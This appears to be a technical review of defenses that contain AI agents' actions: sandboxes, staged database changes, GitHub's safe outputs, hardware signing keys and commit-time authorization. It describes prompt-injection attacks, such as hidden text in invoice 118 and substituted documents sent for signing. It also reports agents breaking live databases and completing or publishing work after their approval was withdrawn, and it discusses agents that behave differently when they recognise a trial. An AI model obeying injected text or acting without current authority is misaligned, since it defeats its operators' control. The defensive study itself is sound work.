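A prototype from December 2025 reverses the arrangement by running commands in the real workspace and keeping the copy as a backup. The sandbox, described in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025), runs read-only commands immediately and blocks commands on a list of destructive ones. Before any other command, it copies the workspace. It then runs the command and checks the exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. The sandbox restores the copy if the code indicates failure and discards the copy otherwise.

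In Yan's tests, the sandbox blocked all 20 destructive commands, let through all 40 harmless ones, and restored the workspace after all 20 failures. These results show that the code works as designed, but they are only weak evidence that it would protect against a capable agent. The blocked commands were already on the list, and the whole test suite had only ten scenarios. The model, Minimind-MoE, had about 26 million parameters, far fewer than the models in commercial coding agents.

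The larger weakness is that rollback depends on the exit code. The sandbox undoes an installation that breaks halfway, but if the agent successfully deletes the wrong folder, the program reports success and the sandbox discards the backup. Yan also acknowledges that restoring files can't undo a request to an outside service.

Yan gives the sandbox's overhead as 14.5%, but the timings in the same paper imply about 39%. Installing a software package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. Most of the extra time went to copying a 250-megabyte workspace, so a larger project would take longer unless the sandbox used a faster snapshot method.

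### PGAIBench

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) provides a much harder test. It put frontier models in charge of live Postgres clusters while other programs were using them. Each cluster had a primary, the machine that accepts changes, and a standby, which keeps its own copy by replaying a log of those changes. The benchmark focuses on valid commands that can cause an outage in a busy database, such as dropping indexes (structures that speed up searches) that look unused or deleting a 5.1-tebibyte table.

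Models acting alone broke live clusters 13 times. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, yet it failed one task in all five attempts. The task only implied that the database must not restart. Three of the attempts broke a live primary. The other two stopped at a rehearsal, and only because the change exceeded a threshold that the model had set for itself. A rehearsal is poorly suited to catching this mistake because a copy can restart without disconnecting any customers, so somebody still has to know that a restart is forbidden.

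PostgresAI proposes to divide the work among three roles:

- The **Analyst**, a model, investigates the problem, drafts a change and rehearses it on a clone. It has no write access to the real database.
- The **Auditor**, a separate model, reads the proposed change along with measurements from the clone. It can approve the change, reject it or send it back.
- The **Actor** is a deterministic program and the only component that can write to the real database. It rehearses every step on a clone and applies only the steps that the Auditor has approved.

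The Analyst can therefore propose changes but can't arm them. The rehearsal first stops any change that breaks queries, blocks other users or stalls the standby. This happens automatically, without a model having to judge the change. The Auditor then checks the changes whose trial looks fine.

PostgresAI then replayed the models' changes. The rehearsal and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others.

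PostgresAI was testing its own architecture, though, and it sells the cloning software that such a design depends on. It describes the replay as retrospective and in-sample, meaning that it used past changes from the same set of cases that informed the design. New kinds of mistakes could be harder to catch. The 378 other changes were "safe or unclassified", so some of the approvals may have been errors that nobody had identified. With only 13 harmful changes, blocking 12 would be compatible with a true blocking rate anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%, even if the sample were random.

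One harmful change still got through both the rehearsal and the review. PostgresAI describes one way a reviewer can make such a mistake. The model GLM-5.3 reviewed a command that makes a column required. Postgres normally locks everyone else out of the table while it checks every row for this. On the clone the table was compact and the command finished quickly, so GLM-5.3 approved it despite the danger of a long lock. Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, blocked almost everything because of noise in the clone's measurements.

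### How a trial differs from the real run

Size is the easiest difference to see. PostgresAI notes that deleting a table takes milliseconds on a copy with 128 rows, while deleting the full 5.1-tebibyte table can stop the standby from keeping up with the primary. A thin clone helps because it contains the full table.

Full-size data doesn't reproduce the traffic, however. Suppose a report has been reading a table for ten minutes when an agent runs a command that needs exclusive use of it. The command has to wait for the report, and every new query on that table then waits behind the command. On a quiet copy there is no report, so the command finishes immediately and looks safe. Some problems appear only at scale. PostgresAI tested a function that creates a temporary table and found that it worked well with no idle connections to the database but ran into severe contention with thousands of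 them.

A trial on one machine can also miss damage to the others. Postgres counts index use separately on each machine, so an index with no recorded use on the primary may be essential on a replica that answers customers' searches. In PGAIBench, Grok 4.7 dropped indexes of this kind and crippled a replica, and checks of the primary alone missed the damage. Some settings also have to change on the standby before they change on the primary, or the standby stops replaying the log. A one-machine copy can't show either problem, so PostgresAI rehearses on a two-machine clone.

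Permissions can differ too. If a trial runs under an administrator's account and the real run doesn't, the real run may stop halfway through because it lacks a permission that the trial didn't test. Kubernetes prevents this mismatch by requiring the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, though this rule is inconvenient for keeping actions inert. The copy may also be out of date. A clone made last night lacks this morning's orders, one of which might violate the rule that the agent wants to add.

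A copy may also have working connections to the outside world. If the accounts department copied its database and payment program, and the program still had the real bank key, a trial payment of invoice 118 would send 4,800 dollars to the supplier. The copy needs a stand-in for the bank, and the stand-in will be only as accurate as its developer's understanding of the real bank.

Even a dry run that is supposed to change nothing may run code that has side effects. Kubernetes' admission controllers, for example, may have side effects in ordinary use, and the one that enforces quotas reduces the available quota when it handles a request. As *KEP-576* explains, Kubernetes' developers therefore had to check all the built-in controllers and change those with side effects. Organizations can also add their own admission controllers, and Kubernetes (2019) accepts a dry run only if all of these explicitly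 declare that they will have no side effects during it. A mistaken declaration can still let a real effect through.

Terraform has a similar weakness. A configuration may contain a data source that runs a local program to look something up, and Terraform normally runs that program while making the plan. If an agent wrote the configuration, its code may run before anyone has reviewed it. The planning step should therefore run on an isolated machine, with credentials that can read the cloud resources but not change them.

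An agent may behave differently if it can tell a trial from the real thing. It could be more careful because it expects someone to be watching, or more careless because it thinks nothing is at stake. Small databases, invented customer names and stand-in replies can reveal that it is a trial. Yan recommends telling the agent directly, because small models sometimes kept repeating a command after the sandbox had blocked it. Telling the agent might well stop the repetition, but it would also make good behavior in the sandbox weaker evidence of what the agent would do outside.

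This matters most when the agent does the job once in the trial and again for real. A component like PostgresAI's Actor reduces the problem by running the stored commands, so the agent can't choose different ones for the real run. The same commands can still behave differently, since a script may contain a condition that is false on the copy and true on the real system. The reviewer therefore has to read the script as well as the trial's results, and the component that runs it should stop if the real run starts to differ from the trial.

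## Keeping write permissions and signing keys away from the agent

In PostgresAI's design, the real database would refuse any change that the Analyst sent directly, because only the Actor can write to it. This makes an action more firmly inert than a queue can by itself. A system such as Cordon has to intercept every route by which the agent could act, and an action takes effect if the system misses its route. If the agent has no credential, the service rejects even a request that was not intercepted, whether it came from an approved tool, a shell command or a script that the agent wrote.

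Most agents work under much looser arrangements, typically using bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an Astrix Security survey of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. About 88% needed credentials, and 53% relied on long-lived keys or tokens. Such secrets often sit in files that any program on the machine can read. In 2025, malicious versions of the programming tool Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already installed there to help search for them. The agent at PocketOS found Railway's token in an ordinary project file.

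### How a pull request gets through GitHub's checks

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs for software projects hosted on GitHub, such as testing each new version. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets an AI agent do some of these jobs. In an ordinary Actions job, all the programs share one virtual machine and can read the tokens stored there. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, this is dangerous when one of the programs is an agent, because it reads material from strangers that may contain a prompt injection.

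Suppose a user reports that a project's installation guide is out of date, and a workflow asks an agent to correct it. The result should be a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can discuss and merge. GitHub divides the work among three jobs.

The agent runs in the first job, with a token that can read the project but not change it. It edits its own copy of the guide and then calls a tool to create the pull request. The tool only checks that the request has the right fields and adds it to a file. It then returns an identifier, which, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, confirms only that the tool has recorded the request. When the agent finishes, the workflow stores this file and a list of the changed lines for later jobs to download.

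In the second job, a model examines the stored request for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. This job has no write permission either, and can only let the workflow continue or stop it. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes the check as on by default, though a project can turn it off or add conventional security scanners. If the check itself breaks down, the workflow stops. By default the check uses the same AI engine as the agent, so it may well share some of the agent's blind spots.

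The third job has permission to create pull requests, and it applies fixed rules regardless of what the model concluded. The agent may request only the types of action that the workflow's author has listed, and the default limit is one pull request per run. The job also removes unsafe text, such as untrusted web addresses and strings that look like credentials. It then creates the pull request with its own token.

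GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, adds two restrictions. Each job that writes may hold only the permissions it needs, so a job that creates issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and tasks) can't also create pull requests. Unless the workflow's author chooses otherwise, the agent also can't decide which existing issue or pull request to act on. The workflow takes the target from the event that started it or from a fixed number in the configuration.

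If a prompt injection in the user's report gave an attacker complete control of the agent, the attacker could make it propose one bad pull request, perhaps with a well-hidden flaw, but couldn't make it delete the project's code or open a hundred pull requests. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within these limits.

A further advantage is that the central rule is easy to verify. GitHub writes it roughly as follows:

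permissions(agent job) ∩ {issues: write, pull-requests: write, contents: write, …} = ∅

The agent's job must have no write permission. A script can check this by reading the workflow file before anything runs, without predicting what the model will do. It is harder to show that the agent can't obtain the third job's credentials some other way, and GitHub relies on a manual security audit for this.

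### Outputs that nobody reviews

A pull request suits this design particularly well because it doesn't change the project's code until somebody merges it. Many other outputs take effect as soon as the third job acts. A comment, for example, immediately becomes visible to everyone who can see the project, and it could contain a secret that the filters missed.

GitHub states that the outputs an author configures may publish content or merge pull requests automatically. Merging is still experimental and happens only after certain policy conditions hold. Another output approves a workflow run that is waiting for approval. If an author enables these outputs without adding a human review, the agent still has no write token, but only the fixed rules and the detection model decide whether the action goes ahead.

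By default, an agent may create only one pull request per run, but it may close up to ten if the author lets it close them. If the agent requests several actions and a later one fails, GitHub doesn't undo the earlier ones, so this is a weaker form of staging than Cordon's.

### A proxy for the model's key

Some authenticated requests can't wait until the agent has finished. The agent has to send text to its model throughout the job, and the company that runs the model requires a key. GitHub keeps this key in a proxy, a program in a separate container (an isolated environment for running software). The agent sends its requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them. Because the agent never receives the key, it can't be tricked into publishing it. A similar gateway holds the credentials for MCP tools.

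But GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against relying on the proxy to tell the agent apart from other code in the agent's container. A malicious program that gets into the container can presumably use the proxy too. It can't steal the key, but it can spend the project's money on model requests for as long as it runs.

The disk may hold other secrets. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and other software, so GitHub gives the agent's container a read-only view of the whole machine and hides selected folders by covering them with empty ones. Saltzer and Schroeder advised against relying on lists of prohibitions like this one. A secret in a folder left off the list would remain readable. The write token's safety doesn't depend on the list, because the token belongs to a job that starts only after the agent has finished.

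### Signing keys in hardware

Some services require a digital signature instead of a token. A program computes the signature from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, because changing even one character makes the check fail.

Agents now sign code changes, documents and software releases, often with private keys stored in ordinary files. A hardware keystore is a chip or card that creates the key and does the signing internally. The computer receives only the signature, so a hijacked agent can't copy the key.

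The agent can still send the chip the wrong document to sign. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) calls this a confused-deputy problem, in which an attacker with no authority of their own misuses that of a legitimate component. The chip cannot detect whether a request comes from the operator's instructions or from hidden text in an email.

Their remedy depends on a digest, a short fingerprint of some data. The SHA-256 function computes a 256-bit digest from a document of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same digest. Before the agent reads any outside material, the operator uses a tool that the agent can't call to register the digest of the document the agent should get signed. When the agent requests a signature, a program in front of the keystore computes the digest of the submitted document and rejects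 the request if it differs from the registered one.

This works only if the document exists in advance. If the operator asks an agent to fix a bug and sign the result, there is nothing to register until the agent has written the fix. In that case, a model judge checks for obvious attacks, and then a person must approve the request. If nobody answers in time, the program rejects it.

Sambrook and Sovio tested this with prompt injections on three models. In 108 runs with the keystore in place but the other checks off, the attacker tried to get a signature that the operator hadn't asked for and succeeded 18 times. In 36 more runs, with the key in an ordinary file for comparison, the attacker tried to get the key itself and succeeded eight times. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 26 of 144 runs (18.1%) without the full design and in none of 144 runs with it.

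The first result shows fairly directly that hardware alone doesn't prevent misuse. The zero is limited evidence, because the operator had registered the right digest before every run. A substituted document has a different digest, so the program had to refuse it, and the test mainly confirmed that the code compared digests correctly. The attack tests also used a software imitation of the keystore, although this shouldn't affect whether two digests match. The unprotected rate depends heavily on the model. A fourth model, MiniMax-M27, followed the injected text in only one of 48 runs, and Sambrook and Sovio left it out of the total.

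Cases without a registered digest are harder because the model judge receives the user's request and a few facts about the file, such as its name and size, but not its contents. When the user had named a contract and the attacker substituted a file with an unrelated name, the judge alone reduced successful attacks from 90% to zero. When the substitute's name looked like a later version of the contract, the judge blocked none of 60 attempts. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that their guarantee can depend only on the digest or the person, not on the judge.

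The tests didn't measure how well a human approver would do. When human approval was required, the attack success rate fell from 87% and 100% on two models to zero, but this was because the requests timed out with nobody there to answer them. In the tests of legitimate work, the test program approved such requests automatically. A tired employee who approves most requests could let many of the same attacks through.

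Checking a digest and signing took about 10 milliseconds with the software keystore and 350 with a real security chip. The judge added roughly a second. When 20 agents shared the chip, 67 of 100 signing requests failed, mostly because the agents' five-minute sessions expired while they waited. The design is therefore better suited to occasional, valuable signatures than to routine requests.

Sambrook and Sovio also warn against using the same key for the agent's requests and the programmers' own tools. Programmers can set up Git to sign through the chip directly. If an agent can run shell commands on that machine, it can get a signature the same way, without any of the checks.

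### Who names the site

A signature meant for one service may be dangerous if another service accepts it. Passkeys, which replace people's passwords, avoid this by using a separate key for each website. The browser tells the user's device which site is asking, so a fake site that tricks the user still can't get a signature that the real site would accept.

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026, applies this idea to agents, with the harness in place of the browser. The harness takes the site's name from the live encrypted connection, in which the server has to prove its identity, and passes the name to a separate program that controls the keys. The model can request an action, but it can't choose which site the signature will be valid for.

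Suppose hidden text in invoice 118 directs the agent to a fake copy of the bank's website. The harness passes the fake site's name to the authenticator, which finds no key for it, so the agent can't log in. If an attacker captured a signature made for another site, the bank would reject it because it contains that site's name.

The authenticator also requires a mandate, a statement that a person signs with their own passkey. The mandate states which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, when the permission ends, and which actions need a fresh approval. For actions that need one, the authenticator sends a summary of the request to the person's phone, and the approval covers only that request.

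None of this helps much if the attacker sends the agent to the real bank with a thief's account number. The site's name is correct and the mandate may allow payments, so only the person can stop the payment, by noticing the account number in the summary. Ganesan acknowledges that attackers can misuse permitted services and that frequent requests may lead people to approve without reading.

Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the system and reports no measurements. Ganesan compares the design with five real incidents and concludes that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. These are the designer's own judgments about attacks that were already known, so they are weak evidence of how the system would perform. On ordinary laptops, the hardware can protect a key from copying, but the authenticator has to rely on software to identify which program is requesting a signature,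 and an attacker with administrator rights could defeat that check.

### Authority that doesn't come from holding a token

Sangam Das, an independent inventor, wrote a series of proposals in 2026 for what they call "execution finality", in which holding a token is never enough. *Execution Finality for Agentic AI* (Das, 2026) puts the decisive check at the sink, just before the action takes effect.

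A protected component examines the proposed action and issues an authorization tied to the action's details, including the tool, the destination and the sink where it will take effect. Before carrying out a request, the sink rebuilds a description of the action from that request. It rejects the request if this description differs from the one in the authorization or if the authorization is out of date.

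In a refund example from Das's *Computation Is Not Authority* (2026), an attacker obtains a valid authorization to refund 50 dollars and changes the request to 5,000. The sink rejects the new request because its digest is different. The agent's side must also prove that it holds a separate secret key, so a copied authorization is useless by itself. DPoP, an internet specification from 2023, set a precedent for this by tying an access token to a key. Comparing the digest again at the sink is the more useful addition, because it catches requests changed after approval.

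Das wrote a demonstration program for the September draft, and it passed all 58 of its tests, which covered altered requests, expired authorizations and attempts to use an authorization at the wrong sink. The complete check took a median of 0.39 milliseconds, excluding the network and the action itself. The draft is about protection rooted in hardware, but the program is ordinary Python code with its keys in normal memory. Das acknowledges both limits, and also that a software library can't prove that every route to an effect passes through the sink.

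The proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. They have no official standing. The IETF's page for a related draft, Das's *Secure and Privacy-Preserving AI Interoperability under Article 6(7)* (2026), lists it as an individual draft with the review status "I-D Exists". It isn't in any of the streams through which drafts become published documents. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them. Das also has pending patent applications on parts of the design, which might discourage others from adopting it.

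### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though the wallet needed signatures from at least three authorized people and the signing keys were kept apart. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose website Bybit's signers used to prepare and approve transactions. The attackers altered the site so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit.

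The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the altered website sent their signing devices a different request that would give the attackers control of the wallet. The signers approved it. The signatures were genuine, so the blockchain accepted them, and the attackers emptied the wallet.

The attackers who stole from Bybit didn't need a private key. Requiring several signers didn't help much, because they all relied on the same website and one altered program could mislead them all. Separation of duty works when each person has an independent view of what they are approving. Bybit also used an AI system to look for suspicious withdrawals, but *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that it probably wasn't designed to examine changes to the website.

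The signers' share of the blame is debatable. Andrew Fierman of the analysis company Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on the hardware device. Rivas and colleagues agree that a careful check could have prevented the theft, but they show why it would have been difficult. Some devices can't display the details of such a request. Others show its main fields, but display the instruction inside it as a long string of characters that few people could interpret. One field showed that this wasn't an ordinary transfer, but Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of the same type in January.

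Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) compares the Bybit theft with earlier thefts from WazirX ($230 million) and Radiant Capital ($50 million), in which the attackers also targeted people and procedures instead of flaws in the code.

An approver judges a description of the action, but its effect depends on the bytes that the key signs. At Bybit, the attackers controlled the program that produced both. Whatever holds the key should therefore decode the action from the bytes itself, apply its rules to the result, show that result to any human approver, and refuse to sign if it can't interpret all of the bytes.

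Rivas and colleagues make two recommendations. One is a simpler wallet that can only make transfers, so that a device can show every request in readable form. The other is an internal service that checks each transaction against a fixed policy, such as a list of permitted destinations. If the service only observed transactions, attackers could bypass it, because the wallet accepted any transaction with enough valid signatures, no matter who submitted it, and the attackers submitted the malicious one themselves. They couldn't bypass the service if it held one of the required keys.

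If an agent writes the summary that a person reads and also supplies the request that the key signs, a prompt injection could make the two differ, putting the person in the same position as Bybit's signers. Keeping the key on a separate machine wouldn't prevent this.

### Invoice 118 with a digest

Sambrook and Sovio suggest that their method could also protect payments if the operator fixes the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice. Suppose the company ordered goods under purchase order 5521. Before the agent opens the email with invoice 118, the accounts program takes the agreed price from the order and the account number from the company's supplier records. The program writes both in a fixed format and registers the digest of that text with the signing service.

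The email contains hidden text, and the agent prepares a payment to a thief's account. The signing service reads the order number, amount and account from the payment order itself, ignoring any summary from the agent. It writes them in the same fixed format and computes a second digest. The values here are made up:

| | Registered by the accounts program | Rebuilt from the agent's payment order |
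|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | 5521 | 5521 |
| Amount | USD 4800.00 | USD 4800.00 |
| Account ending in | 2207 | 9135 |
| Digest begins with | 7c41 | e09b |

The digests differ, so the service doesn't sign. If the agent had used the right account, the digests would have matched, and the service would have signed the same bytes it had just read. The service would also have to mark the approval as used, since a second identical order would produce the same digest.

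The format has to be fixed because "4,800" and "4800.00" have different digests even though they mean the same amount. The registered account number also has to come from the company's own records, for the same reason as in the earlier forged invoice example.

If a person also has to approve the payment, the signing service should show them the amount and account it read from the order, on a screen the agent can't change. Showing the digest wouldn't help, because a person can't tell from "e09b" where the money is going.

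A digest also changes completely if the supplier adds $35 for shipping. The service can't tell whether the amount went up by $35 or $35,000, so it has to refuse the payment or ask a person. The company could instead store the details themselves and allow any payment of up to $5,000 to the supplier's account. Shipping charges would then cause fewer delays, but a misled agent could overpay the supplier by as much as $200.

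## Tying an approval to one exact effect at the moment it happens

A matching digest shows that the payment for invoice 118 is the one somebody approved, but the approval may no longer hold. Suppose a manager approves the payment in the morning, learns at noon that the goods arrived broken, and withdraws the approval. If the agent sends the payment order at one o'clock, the digest still matches, because the amount and the account haven't changed.

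A genuine approval can authorize the wrong thing in two ways. It may cover a different effect from the one that happens, as when a manager approves a payment to the supplier and the agent pays a thief. Or it may cover the effect that happens but rest on facts that have since changed. Programmers use the term **time-of-check to time-of-use** for the flaw in which a program checks a fact and acts on the result after the fact has changed.

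Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first study of such flaws in agents built on language models. They wrote 66 test tasks and combined three remedies: rewriting prompts, monitoring the checked data for changes, and fusing tools so that a check and the action relying on it happen together. Together, these reduced the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%.

### Seventeen flaws in released products

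*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about agent products that took lasting actions that an approval or an operator's policy didn't cover. The vendors have fixed all 17 flaws. Thirteen were in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, two were in Cursor, and two were in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

In 12 of the 17 cases, the approval was too vague or the product ignored part of it, so nothing had to change between the approval and the action for the check to fail. According to OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, an operator could control several machines through one gateway, but an approval to run a command didn't record which machine it was for, so a request could reuse it on a different machine. OpenClaw now stores the machine's identity with the approval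 and refuses to run the command anywhere else. In other cases, the approval screen left out some of a command's arguments, or an approval for one folder also worked in another.

In the remaining five cases, the approval survived a change that should have ended it. GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026) describes approvals that recorded the command for running a script but not the script's contents, so the contents could change before the command ran. OpenClaw's developers fixed this by comparing the script with a snapshot from the time of approval. Their first fix missed two of the programs that run such scripts, and they completed it two days later. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-35648 Detail*, OpenClaw also delivered queued actions without checking them against the current policy, so an action could go through after the operator had tightened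 the rules. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) reports that after a user had approved a tool server once, somebody could edit the server's entry without Cursor asking for approval again.

These advisories don't show how common such flaws are, because most come from one product and Santos-Grueiro's selection rules left out forged approvals and errors in parsing commands. The advisories do suggest that better timing isn't enough, since rechecking the facts at the last moment wouldn't fix an approval that never named the right machine.

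In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents, and found the same weakness. They could measure how firmly eight of the runtimes tied an approval to an action, and in four of those, what runs can change after the approval. They compare this with European payment rules, which require a customer's confirmation code to depend on the amount and the payee, so changing either one invalidates the code.

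An approver may also see a misleading description of the action, as Bybit's signers did. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks for a report to go to their boss, and a compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an outsider. The agent describes the email accurately except for the extra recipient. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all accepted the email when they read this description, but all refused it when they saw a summary that a separate gateway had built from the tool call itself. The gateway stores that call and executes only the stored version, so the agent can't replace it after the approval.

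### Five kinds of evidence

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called **commit-time authorization**. An effect may happen only if, at the moment of commit, at least one complete and current justification covers exactly that effect. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence, which for invoice 118 might look like this:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Invoice 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Somebody with authority approved, and the approval is still in force | The manager hasn't withdrawn the approval |
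| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The supplier's record hasn't changed since the manager saw it |
| Dependency | Earlier steps are complete | The warehouse has recorded the delivery |
| Binding | The approval covers exactly this effect | $4,800 to the account ending in 2207 |
| Eligible path | The request comes from a run or branch of work that may still act | Nobody has canceled the run that prepared the payment |

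Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The policy's author decides which of the other three matter for a particular action.

Let c be the exact effect, and let 𝒞 be the set of justifications presented for it. When a policy requires all five kinds of evidence, c may commit only if

∃ J ∈ 𝒞 : live(J) ∧ current(J) ∧ ready(J) ∧ binds(J, c) ∧ eligible(J)

There must be a justification J whose grant is live, whose premises are current, whose dependencies are ready, whose binding matches c, and whose path is eligible. The system has to evaluate all five conditions against the state of the world at the commit, not when the agent made its plan.

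The position of "∃ J" in the formula is important. The same J has to meet every condition. A weaker checker might go through the conditions separately and accept any evidence that fits each one:

(∃ J : live(J)) ∧ (∃ J : current(J)) ∧ …

This version can approve an effect that nobody currently authorizes.

### Approvals 3 and 4

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the danger with a tracking system in which a ticket's version number goes up whenever the ticket changes. Suppose an agent wants to close a ticket. One approver reads version 7 and agrees, which creates approval 3. A customer then adds a complaint, which creates version 8. A second approver reads version 8 and also agrees, which creates approval 4, but soon withdraws that approval.

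| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Version the approver read | 7 | 8 |
| Is the approval still in force? | Yes | No |
| Is that version still current? | No | Yes |

Neither approval is enough to close the ticket, because the person who gave approval 3 never saw the complaint and the person who gave approval 4 has changed their mind. But a checker that looks for a live grant and a current version separately finds the grant in approval 3 and the version in approval 4, so it closes the ticket.

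CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation of the rule, prevents this by giving every justification an identifier. Each issuer signs the identifier together with its piece of evidence, and CommitGate rejects a justification whose pieces carry different identifiers. In a test case with two such approvals, CommitGate refused the write, but the write went through when Santos-Grueiro removed the identifier check. Such mixing has so far appeared only in constructed cases, and none of the 17 advisories involves it.

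The rule doesn't require every approval to be valid. If the second approver hadn't withdrawn approval 4, CommitGate would still reject the mixed evidence, but it would accept approval 4 with its own evidence and let the agent close the ticket.

### From CommitGate to the sink

When an agent requests an effect, CommitGate goes through the justifications in order:

1. It checks whether the justification contains every piece of evidence that the policy requires. If a piece is missing, CommitGate notes this and goes to the next justification.
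2. It verifies the signatures and looks up the current state, such as whether the approval is in force and which version the ticket has reached.
3. It compares the approved effect with the exact effect in the request.
4. If everything passes, it forwards the request to the sink. If no justification passes, it refuses, and reports whether required evidence was missing or the evidence was complete but invalid.

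The result is provisional, because an approver could withdraw an approval in the few milliseconds between CommitGate's check and the write. The sink therefore repeats the selection and makes the change in one atomic step, so nothing else can happen in between. If the approvals and the ticket are in the same database, the sink can lock both while it works. A withdrawal then takes effect either before the sink's check, causing it to fail, or after the ticket has closed.

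Santos-Grueiro tested this on three simple services, with four authorized and four unauthorized cases for each. Without a guard, all 12 unauthorized effects happened. Rechecking the resource just before the write still let nine through, including every case in which the approval lapsed after the check. CommitGate with an atomic sink stopped all 12 and allowed all 12 authorized effects.

An atomic sink that applied the full rule without CommitGate did equally well, so the protection comes mainly from the final check. CommitGate adds earlier refusals, clearer reasons for them, and a way to try alternative approvals. It becomes necessary for safety when the sink leaves some checks to it, as in one test setup where the sink checked only the state of the grant and the target, and CommitGate checked signatures and binding.

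Atomic checks can also catch problems that agents cause themselves. In a test with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, all five models requested two changes to a ticket at once, and both were approved at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second was out of date. LangChain's approval process applied the second change anyway in all five runs, while the setup with an atomic check rejected it each time.

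Version checks can be too strict, however. An approval tied to the version of the whole ticket becomes invalid when any field changes, even one that nobody considered. In another comparison, checks tied to one counter for the whole service refused all nine harmless cases, while checks tied only to the facts relevant to the effect allowed all nine.

### When another service holds the approval

A lock works if one service controls both the approval and the resource, but they often belong to different owners. For invoice 118, the company records the approval, but the bank makes the payment and can't lock the company's database while paying.

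Santos-Grueiro handles this with a **reservation**, a short-lived permission that the approval service issues for one exact effect after checking that the original approval is valid. The reservation specifies the approval, policy version, effect and resource version, along with an expiry time and a nonce, a random identifier that can be used only once. The sink verifies the reservation and marks the nonce as used in the same atomic step as the change, so a second attempt with that reservation fails.

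The drawback is that withdrawing the approval no longer has an immediate effect. In one scripted case, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, with an expiry at tick 12. The approver withdrew the approval at tick 11, but the sink still accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13. If τ is the lifetime of a reservation and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, an approval can be out of date by up to τ + 2ε when the effect happens. A designer who can't accept this delay needs revocable reservations or a commit that both services coordinate.

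Simpler methods leave a larger gap. In 300 test runs, Santos-Grueiro kept the ticket at version 7 and changed only the approval. A standard web request that goes through only if the resource's version is unchanged did not detect the change. Rechecking both services before the write caught approvals that had already lapsed, but missed those withdrawn just after the check. The reservation method blocked the write in both situations. Each combination of case and defense gave the same result in all 15 runs, which is unsurprising because the model had finished writing its request before anything changed. The 300 runs are therefore much weaker evidence than 300 independent trials would be.

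### How agents act after losing authority

A careful enough agent might notice that it has lost its approval and stop by itself. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval's owner withdrew it or changed one of the facts behind it. Depending on the run, the agent got no signal, got a factual notice, or had a tool for checking the current status.

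These are the runs without a protected sink in which the agent completed the task without authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

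Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused many of its runs under a category for cybersecurity, which also covers harmless security work.

The high numbers without a signal are partly unavoidable, since the agent had no way to discover the change in 22 of the 36 cases. An ordinary read could have revealed it in the other 14, but GPT completed eight of those without authority and Gemma completed 13. A notice helped a great deal. Most of Qwen's remaining failures came from runs where it sent the final request with the preparation, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped only agents that used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

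With the protected sink, no model completed a task without authority. This result was guaranteed because the sink and the scoring program apply the same rule, so both would miss any important fact the rule omitted. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In 42 of the 108 protected runs per model, the agent could still finish legitimately, for example by obtaining fresh evidence. GPT did so in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine.

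A test with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, was closer to ordinary work. The agents fixed a bug, ran the tests and tried to publish the result. They had separate approvals to publish to the live version and to a test version, and their instructions told them to use the test version if they lost the live approval. Santos-Grueiro withdrew the live approval after the agent had read it. When the sink checked only that the code repository hadn't changed, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the live version in all 12 runs. The code they published without authority passed its tests, so a measure of task success would have counted every run as a success.

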